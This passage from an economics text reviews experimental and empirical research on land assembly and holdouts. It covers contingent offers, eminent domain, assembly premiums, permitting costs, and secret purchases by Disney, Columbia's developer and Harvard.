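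Most of the baseline loss came from delay, so its size depends on the 5 per cent charge that the experimenters chose. The charge also applied to sellers who only wanted to keep their land. A seller who refused in all five rounds kept three-quarters of her parcel's value. If the parcel was worth 80 points, she would end up with 60, so she could sensibly accept 65 in the first round. This is probably why the buyer succeeded in a third of the baseline negotiations where the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, although the sums lost were small. Outside the laboratory, an owner who refuses to sell normally keeps the full value of her house unless the neighbours leave.

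### Somewhere else to build

The substitute site was worth a fifth less to the buyer than the pair, yet it reduced strategic refusal about as much as the power to force a sale did. The difference between 6.7 and 4.3 per cent is not statistically significant. Buyers with an alternative bid no less, although theory predicted they would bid slightly less, and far fewer of their offers fell below the benchmark. Winn and McCarter suggest that baseline buyers feared overpaying one seller and having too little left for the other, while buyers with an alternative could take that risk.

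Failed purchases almost disappeared, but buying the substitute counted as a success. Two sellers who held firm could still keep their own parcels, but they could no longer stop the buyer from building, because the buyer could build elsewhere.

Earlier experiments had found even stronger effects when the parcels were perfect substitutes. *The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2011) found that competition between sellers reduced both holdout and the total price. In one of its treatments, which Winn and McCarter describe, the buyer needed any two of three parcels and everyone lost 10 per cent per round. All 64 groups made a deal, after 1.85 rounds on average. Parente and Winn (2012) also had a buyer who needed two parcels out of three, but a computer played the buyer and the sellers had only one chance to accept. Assembly failed in six of the 768 cases in which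 it could have failed.

In those experiments, the buyer could start buying without risk or could easily replace one seller with another. Isaac, Kitchens and Portillo (2016), in *Can buyer "mobility" reduce aggregation failures in land-assembly?*, removed contingent offers, so a buyer could end up with some parcels but no project. Buyers succeeded in assembling a site only about 40 per cent of the time when there was one possible site, but at least 84 per cent of the time when there were competing sites.

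Isaac and colleagues also let buyers choose between a single owner with a large parcel and several owners with small ones. In 24 of 27 successful assemblies, the buyer dealt with the large owner. Cadigan and colleagues found a reason for this preference. Their buyers earned less as the number of sellers rose from one to four. Divided ownership may therefore protect small owners because buyers go to owners with more land instead. It would do little to limit the total land a buyer gets if large owners are willing to sell.

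### How often assembly fails

Failure rates vary widely between experiments. Winn and McCarter reviewed earlier studies with several rounds of bargaining and found rates from 0 to 41.4 per cent, with an average of 8.7 per cent. In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (2018), DeSantis, McCarter and Winn reviewed a somewhat different set and found rates from 0 to 59.4 per cent, with an average of 9.8 per cent. The 59.4 per cent rate probably comes from Isaac and colleagues' single-site version.

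The averages mix treatments in which sellers compete with treatments in which the buyer needs every parcel, so they don't show that a developer faces a one-in-ten risk. Larger groups took longer and failed more often in Cadigan and colleagues' experiments, and four sellers is few compared with the number on a real block or pipeline route.

Owners cannot use these results to estimate their chance of stopping a project they dislike. In the land experiments that Winn and McCarter reviewed, the assembled site was always worth more than the separate parcels. Every refusal that stopped a purchase lost that extra value, and the researchers could not observe whether sellers would also stop a project worth less than the separate parcels. In all but one of the studies, sellers had a cost of selling instead of a value for keeping their land. They could earn money only by selling for more than that cost,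 which gave them a reason to bargain hard that a contented homeowner lacks.

Cadigan, Schmitt, Shupp and Swope (2009) found that sellers tended to ask for more than their parcels were worth to them, and that those who did usually profited from it. Delay costs discouraged such high demands in the 2011 experiments, but buyers and sellers both ended up with less. Zillante, Read and Schwarz (2014) found that even a non-binding request tended to raise the buyer's offer.

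### Contracts, forced sales and taxes

Contingent offers protect the buyer's money but don't stop sellers from asking for more. DeSantis and colleagues list *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac's 2012 experiment on contingent contracts, among the studies in which sellers often asked for more than their land was worth to them and gained by it.

Kitchens and Roomets (2015) compared contingent offers with eminent domain. Their buyer negotiated with four sellers in turn, and everyone knew all the valuations and prices. Under contingent offers, any seller could cancel the whole deal by walking away. Under eminent domain, the buyer could take a parcel by paying a court fee equal to a quarter of the total gain from the project. The gains from trade under the two rules differed by only about 1.5 per cent.

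Forced sales also did poorly in Winn and McCarter's experiment, but there the problem was how much both sides spent in court. The court contest could move the price by at most 20 points, from 40 to 60, and each side should have spent 5 points on it. On average the buyer and the seller spent nearly 16 points each, so together they spent more than the 20 points at stake. Buyers also made more generous offers than theory predicted, yet still used force against at least one seller in 44 per cent of negotiations. Real courts have rules on evidence and fees that this contest leaves out, but the result suggests that an assessment of forced sales should count what both sides spend in court as well as the delay avoided.

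Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer design, tested in an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, in which owners who accepted a contingent offer received a bonus if too few others accepted. Without the bonus, a project can fail because everyone expects it to fail and sees no point in accepting. The bonus gives an owner who expects failure a reason to accept, and if enough owners reason this way, the project goes ahead. Owners who stayed out of a successful sale could earn more than those who sold, so each had a reason to leave the selling to others. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 per cent, and nearly twice as many projects reached the required threshold.

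DeSantis and colleagues tested taxes instead, with one buyer and four sellers. The buyer had to pay any seller who accepted his offer, even if he failed to complete the site, and could resell leftover parcels only at a low market price. Under "revealed assessment", a refused offer became the taxable value of the seller's land. Under "declared assessment", each seller named a price, paid tax on it and had to sell if the buyer would pay that price.

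Both taxes raised the rate of successful assembly by more than half. Declared assessment increased the gains from trade by 124 per cent, and revealed assessment by a statistically insignificant 22 per cent. But neither tax made sellers honest. Under revealed assessment they held out just as often, though for smaller amounts, and under declared assessment they overstated their valuations more often than sellers in the control group.

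Declared assessment works partly by removing the right to refuse. An owner who would never sell has to declare an enormous price and pay tax on it. The experiment included no such owners, because the experimenters gave every seller a valuation between 100,000 and 150,000 in laboratory money.

### Owners who gain when others sell

In most of these experiments, one owner's sale does not change the value of other owners' land. Portillo (2019), in *Land-assembly and externalities*, added a positive spillover, in which a completed project raised the value of neighbouring parcels the buyer had not bought. Segal's model predicts too few sales in this case.

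The participants behaved accordingly. When projects weren't profitable enough for buyers to match the spillover gain in their offers, bargaining took longer and fewer projects succeeded. When they were profitable enough, owners in *Land-Assembly and Externalities* obtained about 65 per cent of the spillover through higher prices, and projects succeeded as often as they did without any spillover. A buyer with more to spend could overcome this kind of reluctance, but had to share the gain with the sellers.

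### Contracts that harm those who don't sign

Most experiments on negative spillovers use the exclusive contracts that Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley described, which let a monopolist keep out a cheaper rival. The customers play the role of landowners.

In *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011), 198 students in Copenhagen played such a game twenty times in changing groups. A monopolist faced two customers and needed only one to sign to keep the rival out. If neither signed, each customer earned 500 points and the monopolist earned 50. If at least one signed, each customer earned 165 plus any payment for signing, and the monopolist earned 500 minus the payments. Exclusion therefore reduced total earnings from 1,050 points to 830.

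The monopolist could always afford to buy one signature. A payment of 336 points made a customer better off than refusing, whatever the other customer did, and left the monopolist with 164. If the monopolist approached the customers in turn, theory predicts that the first would sign for one point or nothing, because they would know that the second would sign for 336. Ames was in the same position on the lane when each lot was worth 90 to the buyer.

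| How the monopolist made offers | Pairs that resisted | Average cost of excluding the rival |
|---|---|---|
| At once, equal payments | 47% | 286 |
| At once, payments could differ | 41% | 254 |
| In turn, second customer saw the first offer | 19% | 248 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 26% | 261 |

Approaching customers one after another significantly raised the exclusion rate, cut resistance by about half and lowered the customers' earnings. The option of making unequal offers did not significantly raise the exclusion rate by itself. The other prediction failed badly, because exclusion cost the monopolist about 250 points instead of the predicted one or none. The journal version, *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), reports the same two findings.

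Exclusion was expensive because first customers refused low offers. When the second customer could see the first offer, no first customer accepted 35 points or less, and the average offer was 182. Refusing was a reasonable bet because the monopolist often offered the second customer too little. After a first refusal, he should have offered the second customer more than 335 points, but he did so less than two-thirds of the time. A quarter of the customers who got such an offer still refused, perhaps because it could be worth as little as one point more than refusing. First customers' refusals can also look like wounded pride, and similar refusals are common in experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and another can reject the split.

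As a result, the second customer also held out about half the time. On those figures, refusing was worth about 329 points on average to the first customer, compared with 347 for signing at the average offer and 166 for signing for one point. The first customer therefore had good reason to refuse a very low offer, because the buyer often failed to sign the second customer. Exclusion in this version became cheaper over the twenty rounds, so a practised buyer may do better than a new one.

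In an earlier experiment by Boone and colleagues, people first played the game with equal payments. Approaching these customers in turn then increased exclusion only if the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that the customers had grown used to good outcomes. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Smith with equal offers, in which exclusion was more likely when the monopolist needed fewer signatures.

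Experiments with secret offers gave mixed results. In the working paper *Naked Exclusion* (2007), Landeo and Spier reported that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude profitably. Boone and colleagues found that secrecy had no significant effect on the exclusion rate, whether the seller made secret offers simultaneously or hid only the first of two offers.

### What talking changed

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that when the seller had to offer all customers the same terms, letting the customers talk to each other reduced exclusion and led the seller to make more generous offers. When the seller could offer different terms, he responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely than under equal terms. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added the would-be rival as a participant and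 found that messages between the rival and the customers helped the customers coordinate on refusing.

Frye, Isaac and Kitchens (2022), in *Neighborhood Sorting Through Parcel Acquisitions With Negative Externalities*, studied the same problem using land. Eight owners had parcels around the edge of a square grid. One buyer could buy as many as he liked, and each purchase lowered the value of the parcels that other people still held, by 5 points after the first purchase and by 110 after the seventh. Two other buyers wanted one parcel each, and their purchases did not lower the value of anyone else's parcel.

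In one version, the researchers expected the main buyer to get all eight parcels, although each was worth only 118 to 125 points to him. The most any owner valued a parcel at was 190 points, but that value would fall to 80 once he had bought the other seven. The participants would get a combined 960 points if he bought all eight parcels, compared with 1,123 if he bought only two.

In sessions where participants could chat, the buyer never got all eight parcels and averaged about 3.6. Without chat, he averaged about 5. This fits the idea that neighbours who talk can resist a harmful buyout, but the results are preliminary and come from eight sessions with chat and four without. The owners also did not refuse consistently. Where theory predicted the buyer would get only two parcels, he averaged 3.7 with chat and 3.4 without.

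Part of the difference may also come from lost time. The buyer had twelve minutes and could also chat with sellers, and long haggling with one kept him from approaching the others. In one session a participant noticed this and urged the sellers to keep bartering with the buyer but not to sell.

The chat logs contain both promises and defections. In one group, an owner asked "can we all agree to not sell", and another replied that he had a couple of offers and was selling for 110. In another group, somebody sold soon after an owner typed "HOLD FIRM PEOPLE". The others joked that they should form a homeowners' association, a body that can make rules for its members' properties, to make the buyer's life "mildly" inconvenient. The software gave them no way to create one, so the seller faced no penalty.

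## What land prices show about the cost of refusal

Property records cover thousands of sales by real homeowners, which laboratory experiments cannot provide. But the records do not include the offers that owners turned down or the lowest prices they would have accepted, so economists look for the effects of refusal in the prices of land that did sell.

### How a price can reveal refusals

Suppose a city has many small lots, each worth $400,000, and a few double lots, each worth $1 million because an apartment building fits on them. Joining two small lots costs $50,000 in legal work, demolition and grading. A builder could pay up to $950,000 for a pair, or $475,000 a lot, and if builders compete, the owners will get about that much. The assembly premium, which is the extra that assemblers pay over what similar land sells for in other uses, is about 19 per cent in this example.

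If owners sell readily, the premium should not last. Builders will keep joining lots until double lots are common enough to sell for only $850,000. A pair of small lots is then worth $800,000 to an assembler, the same as the two lots would sell for separately, so nobody pays extra. If refusals stop most assemblies, double lots stay scarce and the premium persists, so the owners who do sell receive a premium that exists because others refused.

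Brooks and Lutz (2010), in *Sclerosis of the City*, an early draft of their Los Angeles study, gave this reasoning a formula. If V(p) is the price of a lot of size p, and δ is the cost of joining two lots, the gain still available from one more assembly is:

s = V(2p) − δ − 2V(p)

Without obstacles, s is zero. The premium measures s correctly only if two assumptions hold. The first is that anyone can become a developer, because competition then passes the whole gain to the landowners. The second is that the obstacles restrict the supply of assembled land without making buyers less willing to pay. If either assumption is wrong, the premium probably understates the obstacles.

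In the example, builders are competing for scarce sites, so every seller could accept the first offer and still get $475,000, including the extra $75,000. The premium is therefore not evidence of profit from strategic refusal.

### Premiums in four places

Brooks and Lutz followed all 2.2 million parcels in Los Angeles County over eleven years. Cunningham (2013) identified Seattle lots that ended up in assemblies and looked up their earlier sales. *Land assembly* (Fu, McMillen and Somerville, 2002) used more than 700 sales of Hong Kong lots that builders later redeveloped. *Hold out in land assembly for residential development* (Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, 2021) covered Flanders, in Belgium, and also reported the Hong Kong range in the table.

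| Place | Study | Average premium | Which parcels sold for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | Brooks and Lutz | 15–40% | Small ones, per square foot |
| Seattle | Cunningham | 18% | Those that made up a small part of the site, and perhaps those near its centre |
| Hong Kong | Fu and colleagues | 14–20% | The last lot; earlier ones sold at a discount |
| Flanders | Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts | 17% on plots with a house, none on empty plots | The last plot (about 9% extra) and small ones |

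The measured premium for assembly depends heavily on the comparison. Flemish developers paid 75 per cent more per square metre for assembly parcels than for parcels they built on individually. Most of that gap disappeared once Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts accounted for plot size, location and the existing house, leaving a premium of about 10 per cent for all plots together.

In Los Angeles, Brooks and Lutz compared assembly sales with teardowns, which are houses that buyers demolished soon after the sale. A buyer who plans to demolish a house pays only for the land. According to the American Economic Association, Brooks and Lutz assumed that assemblers would demolish the houses too. If some assemblers kept the buildings, part of the premium they paid over teardown prices was for a usable house.

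Their range of 15 to 40 per cent comes from two methods. According to Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, comparing different parcels gave 34 to 42 per cent, while a repeat-sales method, which follows the price of the same parcel from one sale to the next, gave 15 to 21 per cent. The lower result suggests that assemblers had chosen parcels with lasting advantages not shown in the records. Two earlier versions, the 2010 draft and *Sclerosis of the City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2011), put the premium higher, at 50 to 65 per cent. The repeat-sales figure is safer to use, and it is close to the results from the other three places.

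### Small parcels and last sellers

An average premium could arise without any strategic refusal, so researchers looked at which owners got the largest premiums. Eckart and Strange each predicted that owners of small parcels would ask for more per square metre, because even a high price for a small parcel adds little to the developer's total bill. Results from Los Angeles, Seattle and Flanders fit this prediction. In Los Angeles, developers paid more per square metre for smaller parcels even within a single assembly.

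But the cost of moving could produce the same pattern. If every household wants $50,000 for the trouble of leaving, that adds $25 a square foot to the price of a 2,000-square-foot lot and $5 to that of a 10,000-square-foot lot. An owner who refuses to sell without that payment sincerely prefers to stay.

Developers in Los Angeles also preferred large parcels. In the 2010 draft, about 1 per cent of parcels became part of an assembly, and a lot that was 10 per cent larger was 0.1 percentage points more likely to be included. Without obstacles, developers should start with the smallest lots, which gain the most value per square foot from joining a larger site. Brooks and Lutz therefore inferred that negotiating with many owners is expensive. The buyers in Isaac and colleagues' experiment also preferred to deal with one large owner.

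The last seller did best in both places where researchers checked. In Flanders, the last plot with a house sold for about 9 per cent more than the others in the same kind of project. In Hong Kong, the last lot earned a premium, while lots that developers bought earlier sold at a discount. Fu and colleagues explain that developers paid less for the earlier lots to offset the high price they expected the last owner to demand. The early sellers therefore paid for part of the last owner's gain. All the lots in the Hong Kong sample were redevelopment sites, so an early seller may still have got more than the lot was worth in its existing use.

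This is the reverse of the lane with three houses, where the first seller got the most. Prices that rise towards the end fit projects that need every parcel. They are some evidence that fear of being left behind did not drive the typical sale in these two places, although neither study set out to test for it. The last seller may have received a premium because she liked her house most, rather than because she delayed strategically, since a developer naturally buys first from people who are glad to go.

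An architect can leave out a corner of a site more easily than the middle. Cunningham found some evidence that parcels near the centre of a Seattle site sold for a larger premium than those at its edge. He took this as a sign that developers keep some freedom over the design, or that owners believe they do.

Empty plots in Flanders sold for no premium. They tended to lie farther from town centres, in areas with more undeveloped land, so a developer could more easily turn to another owner if one refused. But the difference in premium between empty and built plots seemed to persist even within the same site, where location can't explain it. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts suggest that owners of houses have more bargaining power. Another possible explanation is that selling an empty plot doesn't require anyone to move out.

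### Refusals that leave no sale

When an owner's refusal ends a project, no sale is recorded, so Cunningham's 18 per cent premium applies only to land in assemblies that succeeded. It does not show what the average owner asked for, and it leaves out owners who would not sell at any price. A premium also does not show how often assemblies fail, since it could be 18 per cent whether one attempt in ten failed or nine in ten.

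Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts came closer to observing failed projects by starting with building permits. Each permit listed the project's parcels, so they could check whether the developer had built there by 2020. By then, 94 per cent of parcels in single-plot projects had been developed or redeveloped, compared with 91 per cent in assembly projects. The gap stayed at about three percentage points after they adjusted for location and other differences.

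Some of the buildings may be missing because an owner refused to sell, since Flemish developers can apply for a permit on land they do not own. Others may have had too few buyers for the flats, or may still have been under construction. Slow construction probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap was larger among older permits, issued by 2013. Developers whom owners turn away at the start have little reason to apply for a permit, so the true failure rate for attempted assemblies is likely to be higher than 9 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

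Old maps also show land that nobody assembled. Lindenthal, Eichholtz and Geltner (2017), in *Land Assembly in Amsterdam, 1832-2015*, compared the city's lots in 1832, 1860 and 2015. They tried to predict which pairs of neighbouring lots would merge, not to estimate a premium. Their predictions used the lots' shape and rental value, and records about the people who owned or lived in them. They expected neighbours with similar backgrounds to agree more easily, and owners who lived in their buildings to be harder to move.

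Physical features and rental values explained 45 per cent of the merging between 1832 and 1860. Adding social characteristics, such as occupation and religion, raised this to 53 per cent. Over the whole period to 2015, the 1832 owners' characteristics no longer had a significant effect. Those owners had long been dead, and an owner's attachment to a house protects it only while she or someone who feels the same way owns it. A study of a few years' sales would miss this limit on refusal.

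Property ownership in Amsterdam stayed divided long after the original owners had died. In 1832, 60 per cent of the city's property owners had just one dwelling. Over the next 183 years, the median privately owned, built-on lot grew only from 68.5 to 105.9 square metres. The maps cannot show how much of this slow change was due to owners refusing to sell and how much to building rules or a lack of interested buyers.

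### Zoning, hidden quality and neighbours

A premium can also come from regulation. If a city allows large buildings on only a few blocks, developers will pay more for land on those blocks even if every owner is willing to sell. The American Economic Association raises this possibility for Los Angeles, and the 2010 draft did not rule it out. Brooks and Lutz thought the evidence for bargaining problems was strong, but they did not conclude from it that regulation mattered less.

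Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts tested one version of this explanation. New buildings on assembled sites had 1.45 square metres of floor for each square metre of land, against 1.14 on single plots, so assemblers might have been paying for permission to build more. But the premium hardly changed when the researchers accounted for this difference, so it is unlikely that assemblers had simply picked streets with looser rules. The test does not show whether rules across the region keep large sites scarce.

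They also checked whether assemblers had bought better houses. Energy certificates showed that the houses in assembly projects used less energy on average, but adjusting for this barely changed the premium. The comparison is still looser than it looks, because only 39 per cent of the parcels were in a census tract with sales for both kinds of project.

Winn and McCarter suggest that a developer who needs adjoining plots has to approach people who were not planning to sell, and that these people may want more money. The certificates also help test this idea. Flemish sellers needed one only if they advertised their house, so a missing certificate suggests that the developer approached the owner directly. About 62 per cent of the houses in assembly projects had a certificate, compared with 60 per cent in single-plot projects, and adjusting for this barely changed the premium. Many of the owners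 in these assemblies had apparently already decided to move, so their prices are a poor guide to what it would take to buy out people who want to stay.

No adjustment can add the losses or gains of neighbours who never sold, because the premium includes only the sellers' prices.

A damaging buyout could even look like a well-functioning market. On the lane, the buyer paid an average of about 53 a house. If similar houses on undisturbed lanes sold for 100, a researcher would record a discount of 47 per cent. Researchers usually take the lack of a premium to mean that refusals are causing no trouble. A premium can show that cities assemble too little land, but even without one, owners may have sold one by one what they would have refused to sell together.

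### When the buildings disappear at once

Disasters allow a different comparison, because they clear many properties at once. A fire in November 1872 destroyed hundreds of buildings in downtown Boston. Hornbeck and Keniston (2017) found in *Creative Destruction* that land values then rose substantially on both the burned plots and nearby unburned ones. The American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017) puts the increase at about $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million value of the burned buildings. By 1882, buildings in the area were worth 67 per cent more than they would have been without the fire.

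Before the fire, an owner who put up a fine building paid the whole cost but shared the benefit with the neighbours. The building also earned less rent if the street around it stayed shabby, so each owner had a reason to wait for the others. After the fire, owners could count on their neighbours to rebuild, which made a better building worth the cost. Hornbeck and Keniston also looked at earlier fires that had burned single buildings. Land values on those plots typically did not rise, which suggests that the gain in 1872 came from owners rebuilding at the same time and not just from the plots being cleared.

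The fire is weaker evidence about refusals to sell. It removed the old buildings but left the land divided among separate owners, who still did not cooperate. Landowners mostly rebuffed the city's attempts to take land for wider streets, and efforts to gather all the bootmakers in one street mostly failed, yet the district improved. Owners had held it back mainly by ignoring how rebuilding would benefit their neighbours, which can happen even when nobody has offered to buy the land.

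A single buyer of the whole district would have counted the gains on every plot and so might have rebuilt it sooner. But that buyer would probably have faced the same reluctance to sell that the bidder faces in Segal's takeover example.

Boston was also growing fast and had few rules on land use, so rebuilding paid unusually well. In *Barriers to urban spatial development*, Fu and Shi (2022) studied Christchurch, New Zealand, before and after the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. They found that where a whole neighbourhood lost buildings, land values rose if it was central and fell if it was not. Fu and Shi conclude that owners in the centre had been holding back denser building because each owner's decision to redevelop depended on what the neighbours decided. In both cities, the gain in land value does not include what residents and tenants lost.

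### What public permission costs

Los Angeles has an unusual market for land that comes with approved building plans. Some landowners get a complete set of plans approved and then sell the land with "ready-to-issue" permits, so the buyer can start building immediately. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, used this market to estimate what developers will pay to avoid the approval process.

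Vacant lots with approved permits were in denser neighbourhoods, where land costs more, so comparing their median price of $948,000 with the $299,000 median for lots without permits would be misleading. Soltas and Gruber therefore looked at properties that owners had advertised more than once. They compared price changes on land that gained or lost approval with price changes on land that stayed unapproved. They used a language model to identify which lots had permits, based on estate agents' descriptions. When it classified a lot as fully approved, human reviewers agreed 92 per cent of the time.

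Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50 per cent on average, or $48 per square foot. Fees and drawings account for little of this. Fees due before the permit is issued come to about 1.2 per cent of the value of unapproved land, and architects and engineers cost about 12.6 per cent, part of which a developer would have to pay anyway. Much of the premium is what buyers pay to avoid waiting. Among similar projects, land bought without approval had a 35 per cent chance of having a finished building within four years of purchase, and approval raised that chance by about 10 percentage points.

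On a $400,000 lot, approval would add about $200,000 to the price, while being part of an assembly would add between $60,000 and $160,000. Public permission in Los Angeles therefore seems to cost a developer at least as much as the scarcity of assembled land does. The two figures can't simply be added together, because the assembly premium may already include some of the effects of regulation. The samples also differ, since Soltas and Gruber's main estimate of the approval premium is for vacant land, whereas Brooks and Lutz measured the assembly premium on land whose buildings were due for demolition.

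Neighbours account for some of the cost of permission. In the city of Los Angeles, any project with 50 or more homes needs a discretionary planning review, as do smaller ones that ask for exceptions to the zoning rules. Opponents can appeal the decision to a commission of political appointees, which holds public hearings. About three in four developments with five or more homes also go through some form of state environmental review, and one in five of those reviews leads to an appeal. People who own no part of the site can therefore delay a project, and California planners report that developers often abandon proposals during these reviews.

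The 50 per cent figure, like the assembly premium, leaves out absolute refusals. It measures what developers pay for permission that a landowner managed to get. A project that officials would never approve does not come onto the market with permits, just as a house whose owner would never sell does not appear in the sales records.

Large builders often avoid buying land until they know whether they can build on it. Soltas and Gruber note that the two biggest American homebuilders control about 80 per cent of their combined acreage through options, which they intend to use once they have the main approvals. An option also fixes the price of the land before its owner can learn from a public hearing what the buyer plans to build.

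## Secret buyers: Disney, Columbia, Harvard and California Forever

Owners who knew that Disney or Harvard wanted their land would ask for more, and an option doesn't hide who is buying. Such buyers therefore hide their names, and if they need many parcels, they also hide that one buyer wants them all. Kelly describes the usual method as double-blind. The owners don't know that anyone is assembling a site, and the agents who visit them usually don't either.

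### How a secret purchase works

The buyer first sets up several shell companies with unrelated names. Each appears in the land records as the owner of only a few parcels, so anyone who looks up recent sales sees several small buyers. *On the Problem of Resolving Monopoly Holdouts Without Requiring Eminent Domain* (Ridley, 2023) lists six shell companies that Disney used in Florida, including Tomahawk Properties, Bay Lake Properties and Ayefour, a pun on I-4, the nearby interstate.

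A lawyer or other go-between then hires separate agents for the companies without telling the agents who the client is. An agent who doesn't know about the project can't reveal it by accident or sell the information to an owner. When Disney assembled about 3,000 acres in Virginia in the early 1990s, it took care that the agents did not know about one another, even if they worked for the same firm.

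The order of purchases matters too. One deal for a large tract secures a lot of land and starts fewer rumours than fifty small deals, so Disney in Florida and the developer of Columbia, Maryland, both bought large tracts early. The buyer then tries to get the parcels the project needs while their owners still think of them as ordinary farms or houses, and can leave the rest for later. A buyer who has taken only options can still abandon the project at little cost.

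The buyer discloses the project once he has secured its core. He normally has to disclose it eventually, because permits require public applications. The remaining owners can then ask for far more, but he no longer depends on most of them.

American law allows all this. A buyer whose existence the seller doesn't know about is an "undisclosed principal", and a contract that his agent signs still binds the seller. The Restatement (Second) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats hiding a buyer's identity to keep the price down as legitimate. A federal appeals court has called secret agents a "common arms-length business practice" among developers of shopping centres. But the arrangement must not make the seller's obligations heavier, and the seller keeps the usual defences to a contract, including fraud, so an agent who lies about his client puts the deal at greater risk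 than one who says nothing about him.

AI companies also buy land quietly. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had bought about 1,400 acres next to its 2,250-acre Hyperion data-centre site in Louisiana without announcing it. Local officials have also signed nondisclosure agreements in some data-centre projects.

### Disney, Columbia and Harvard

| | Disney, central Florida | Columbia, Maryland | Harvard, Allston |
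|---|---|---|---|
| Land | About 28,000 acres | More than 13,000 acres | 52 acres |
| Period | December 1964 to 1967 | November 1962 to January 1965 | About a decade, to 1997 |
| Early price per acre | As low as about $100 | $630 | About $1.7 million on average |
| Later prices | Rose steeply after a newspaper story in October 1965 | Nearly $1,000 before any announcement, then about $3,000 for one large tract | No figures |

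Disney's secret lasted less than a year. The first of its six shell companies dates from December 1964, and county records show 64 purchases by four of them. Its early purchases included 8,380 acres of swamp and brush, and its agents sometimes got large tracts for little more than $100 an acre. On 21 October 1965 Emily Bavar revealed in the local newspaper that Disney was the buyer, and on 15 November Walt Disney announced the resort. Prices of nearby land then soared, according to the American Economic Association, though Disney still found it worthwhile to keep buying. An owner who had waited until November, perhaps by luck, could get many times more than a neighbour who had sold in the spring at the price of swampland.

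Florida then gave Disney powers it couldn't have bought, through the Reedy Creek district, a public corporation formed in 1966 to manage the company's land. Disney gained control over land use at the resort, an exemption from state zoning laws and the power to condemn property outside the original boundaries. It had bought most of the core without eminent domain, but because it later gained that power, it is an awkward example of a developer that didn't need it. Disney has kept its records of the negotiations private, so Ridley could not tell whether any owner had held out or whether a refusal had ever put the project at risk.

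The records for Columbia, a planned town between Baltimore and Washington, are much fuller, and include the memoir of Robert Moxley, a local estate agent. In late 1962 the developer James Rouse used a shell company to buy 1,039 acres from Moxley and his relatives for $630 an acre. Moxley did not know he was selling to the project, but he suspected that somebody wanted more land in the area and started looking for other owners willing to sell. Rouse's five shell companies, all directed by one lawyer, became his customers.

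In the next phase Rouse bought 5,793 acres, including 4,368 in May 1963, which gave neighbours little time to share what they knew. That month's purchases included the Dasher property, which connected the rest of the site. Rouse would have abandoned his plan for the town without it. An owner who knew this could have asked for a large share of the project's value, but Rouse had not yet told even his own estate agent that he was the buyer.

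Soon afterwards Moxley read a newspaper article about Rouse's other developments and guessed that Rouse was his client. Rouse met him, asked him to hurry and told him to keep the name secret. By then the price was approaching $1,000 an acre, almost 60 per cent more than Moxley's family had received. Rouse had announced nothing, so steady buying alone seems to have pushed prices up.

Three wealthy owners who had no need to sell still held large tracts. One sold fairly easily because he wanted to invest the money in bank shares. Another kept asking who was buying all the land. Moxley avoided the question, took options on 4,000 acres elsewhere in the county, including a golf course, and offered them in exchange. In October 1963 the owner agreed to sell his 1,000 acres for $3 million. The third wanted to avoid the tax on a sale, and after nearly a year of talks he accepted a lease.

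Some owners never sold. Nancy Smith turned down $3 million for her farm of about 300 acres, ten times its original price by Ridley's account. When the state took part of her land for a road, she refused to cash the compensation cheque. Her refusal looks as sincere as Gladys Rife's in Cheshire. It saved most of her farm, but Rouse still built the town around her and the other holdouts, leaving so many gaps that Ridley compares the site map to Swiss cheese.

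Harvard's purchases show that secrecy can also work in a city. The university used a development company to buy 14 parcels in Allston, a neighbourhood of Boston, for $88 million, and revealed the purchases only in June 1997. It said that owners would have drastically raised their prices if they had known who was buying. That is plausible, but Kelly reports no later sales in Allston that would show how much Harvard saved. The political damage is clearer. Boston's mayor mimicked the university, saying "We're from Harvard, and we're going to do what we want", and Harvard spent years repairing relations, partly through voluntary payments to the government in place of property tax.

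These cases are a poor guide to how often secrecy works. People write about the theme park and the planned town because the buyer succeeded, while a buyer who gives up after three parcels can resell them without anyone learning of his plan.

### Whether secrecy can replace eminent domain

Kelly argues that a private developer can avoid holdouts by hiding the project from the owners, but that a government can't, because it has to discuss a project such as a new airport in public before it buys the land. He concludes that governments need eminent domain for public projects but generally should not use it for private developers. He also worries that developers who can get land through eminent domain, often without paying the full cost, have a strong reason to lobby for it.

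Forced sales can also transfer land to a buyer who values it less than its owners do, which secret purchases don't. In one of Kelly's examples, land is worth $2 million to its owners and $1.8 million to a developer, but the government thinks it is worth only $1.5 million to the owners, so it forces a sale that destroys $200,000 of value. A secret buyer would offer at most $1.8 million, and the owners would refuse.

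Kelly's argument is about the total gain, regardless of who gets it. On the ten-house block, a secret buyer could pay each owner slightly more than $500,000 and keep nearly all of the $2 million the project creates. The owners would be no worse off, but they would have no chance to bargain for a share of the gain. Even a voluntary purchase can destroy value when sales harm the neighbours, as on the lane.

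Another objection is that owners may find out about the plan. Kelly replies that even city developers have kept large projects secret. In West Palm Beach, Florida, two developers used twenty brokers to buy more than 300 parcels from 240 owners in nine months. This example comes from a brief supporting the homeowners in *Kelo*, and its author had no reason to list failures. Kelly adds that a buyer whose plan leaks can resell the land for about what he paid. This may be true of farmland, but the assumption matters a lot, because in Miceli and Segerson's model even a modest loss on each leftover house can keep a buyer from starting.

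A developer whose secret leaked might ask the government to condemn the remaining parcels. Kelly would have the government refuse even if the project were worthwhile, because developers who could count on condemnation would have less reason to keep their plans secret.

Secret buying doesn't help with an owner who would refuse any price. Kelly thinks such owners are very rare, and that losing a few good projects to them would do less harm than letting private developers use eminent domain whenever they face a refusal. Columbia partly supports his view, since Rouse lost only a piece of the site when Smith refused to sell and could still build the town. A refusal would do more damage to a railway or runway, which needs an unbroken strip of land.

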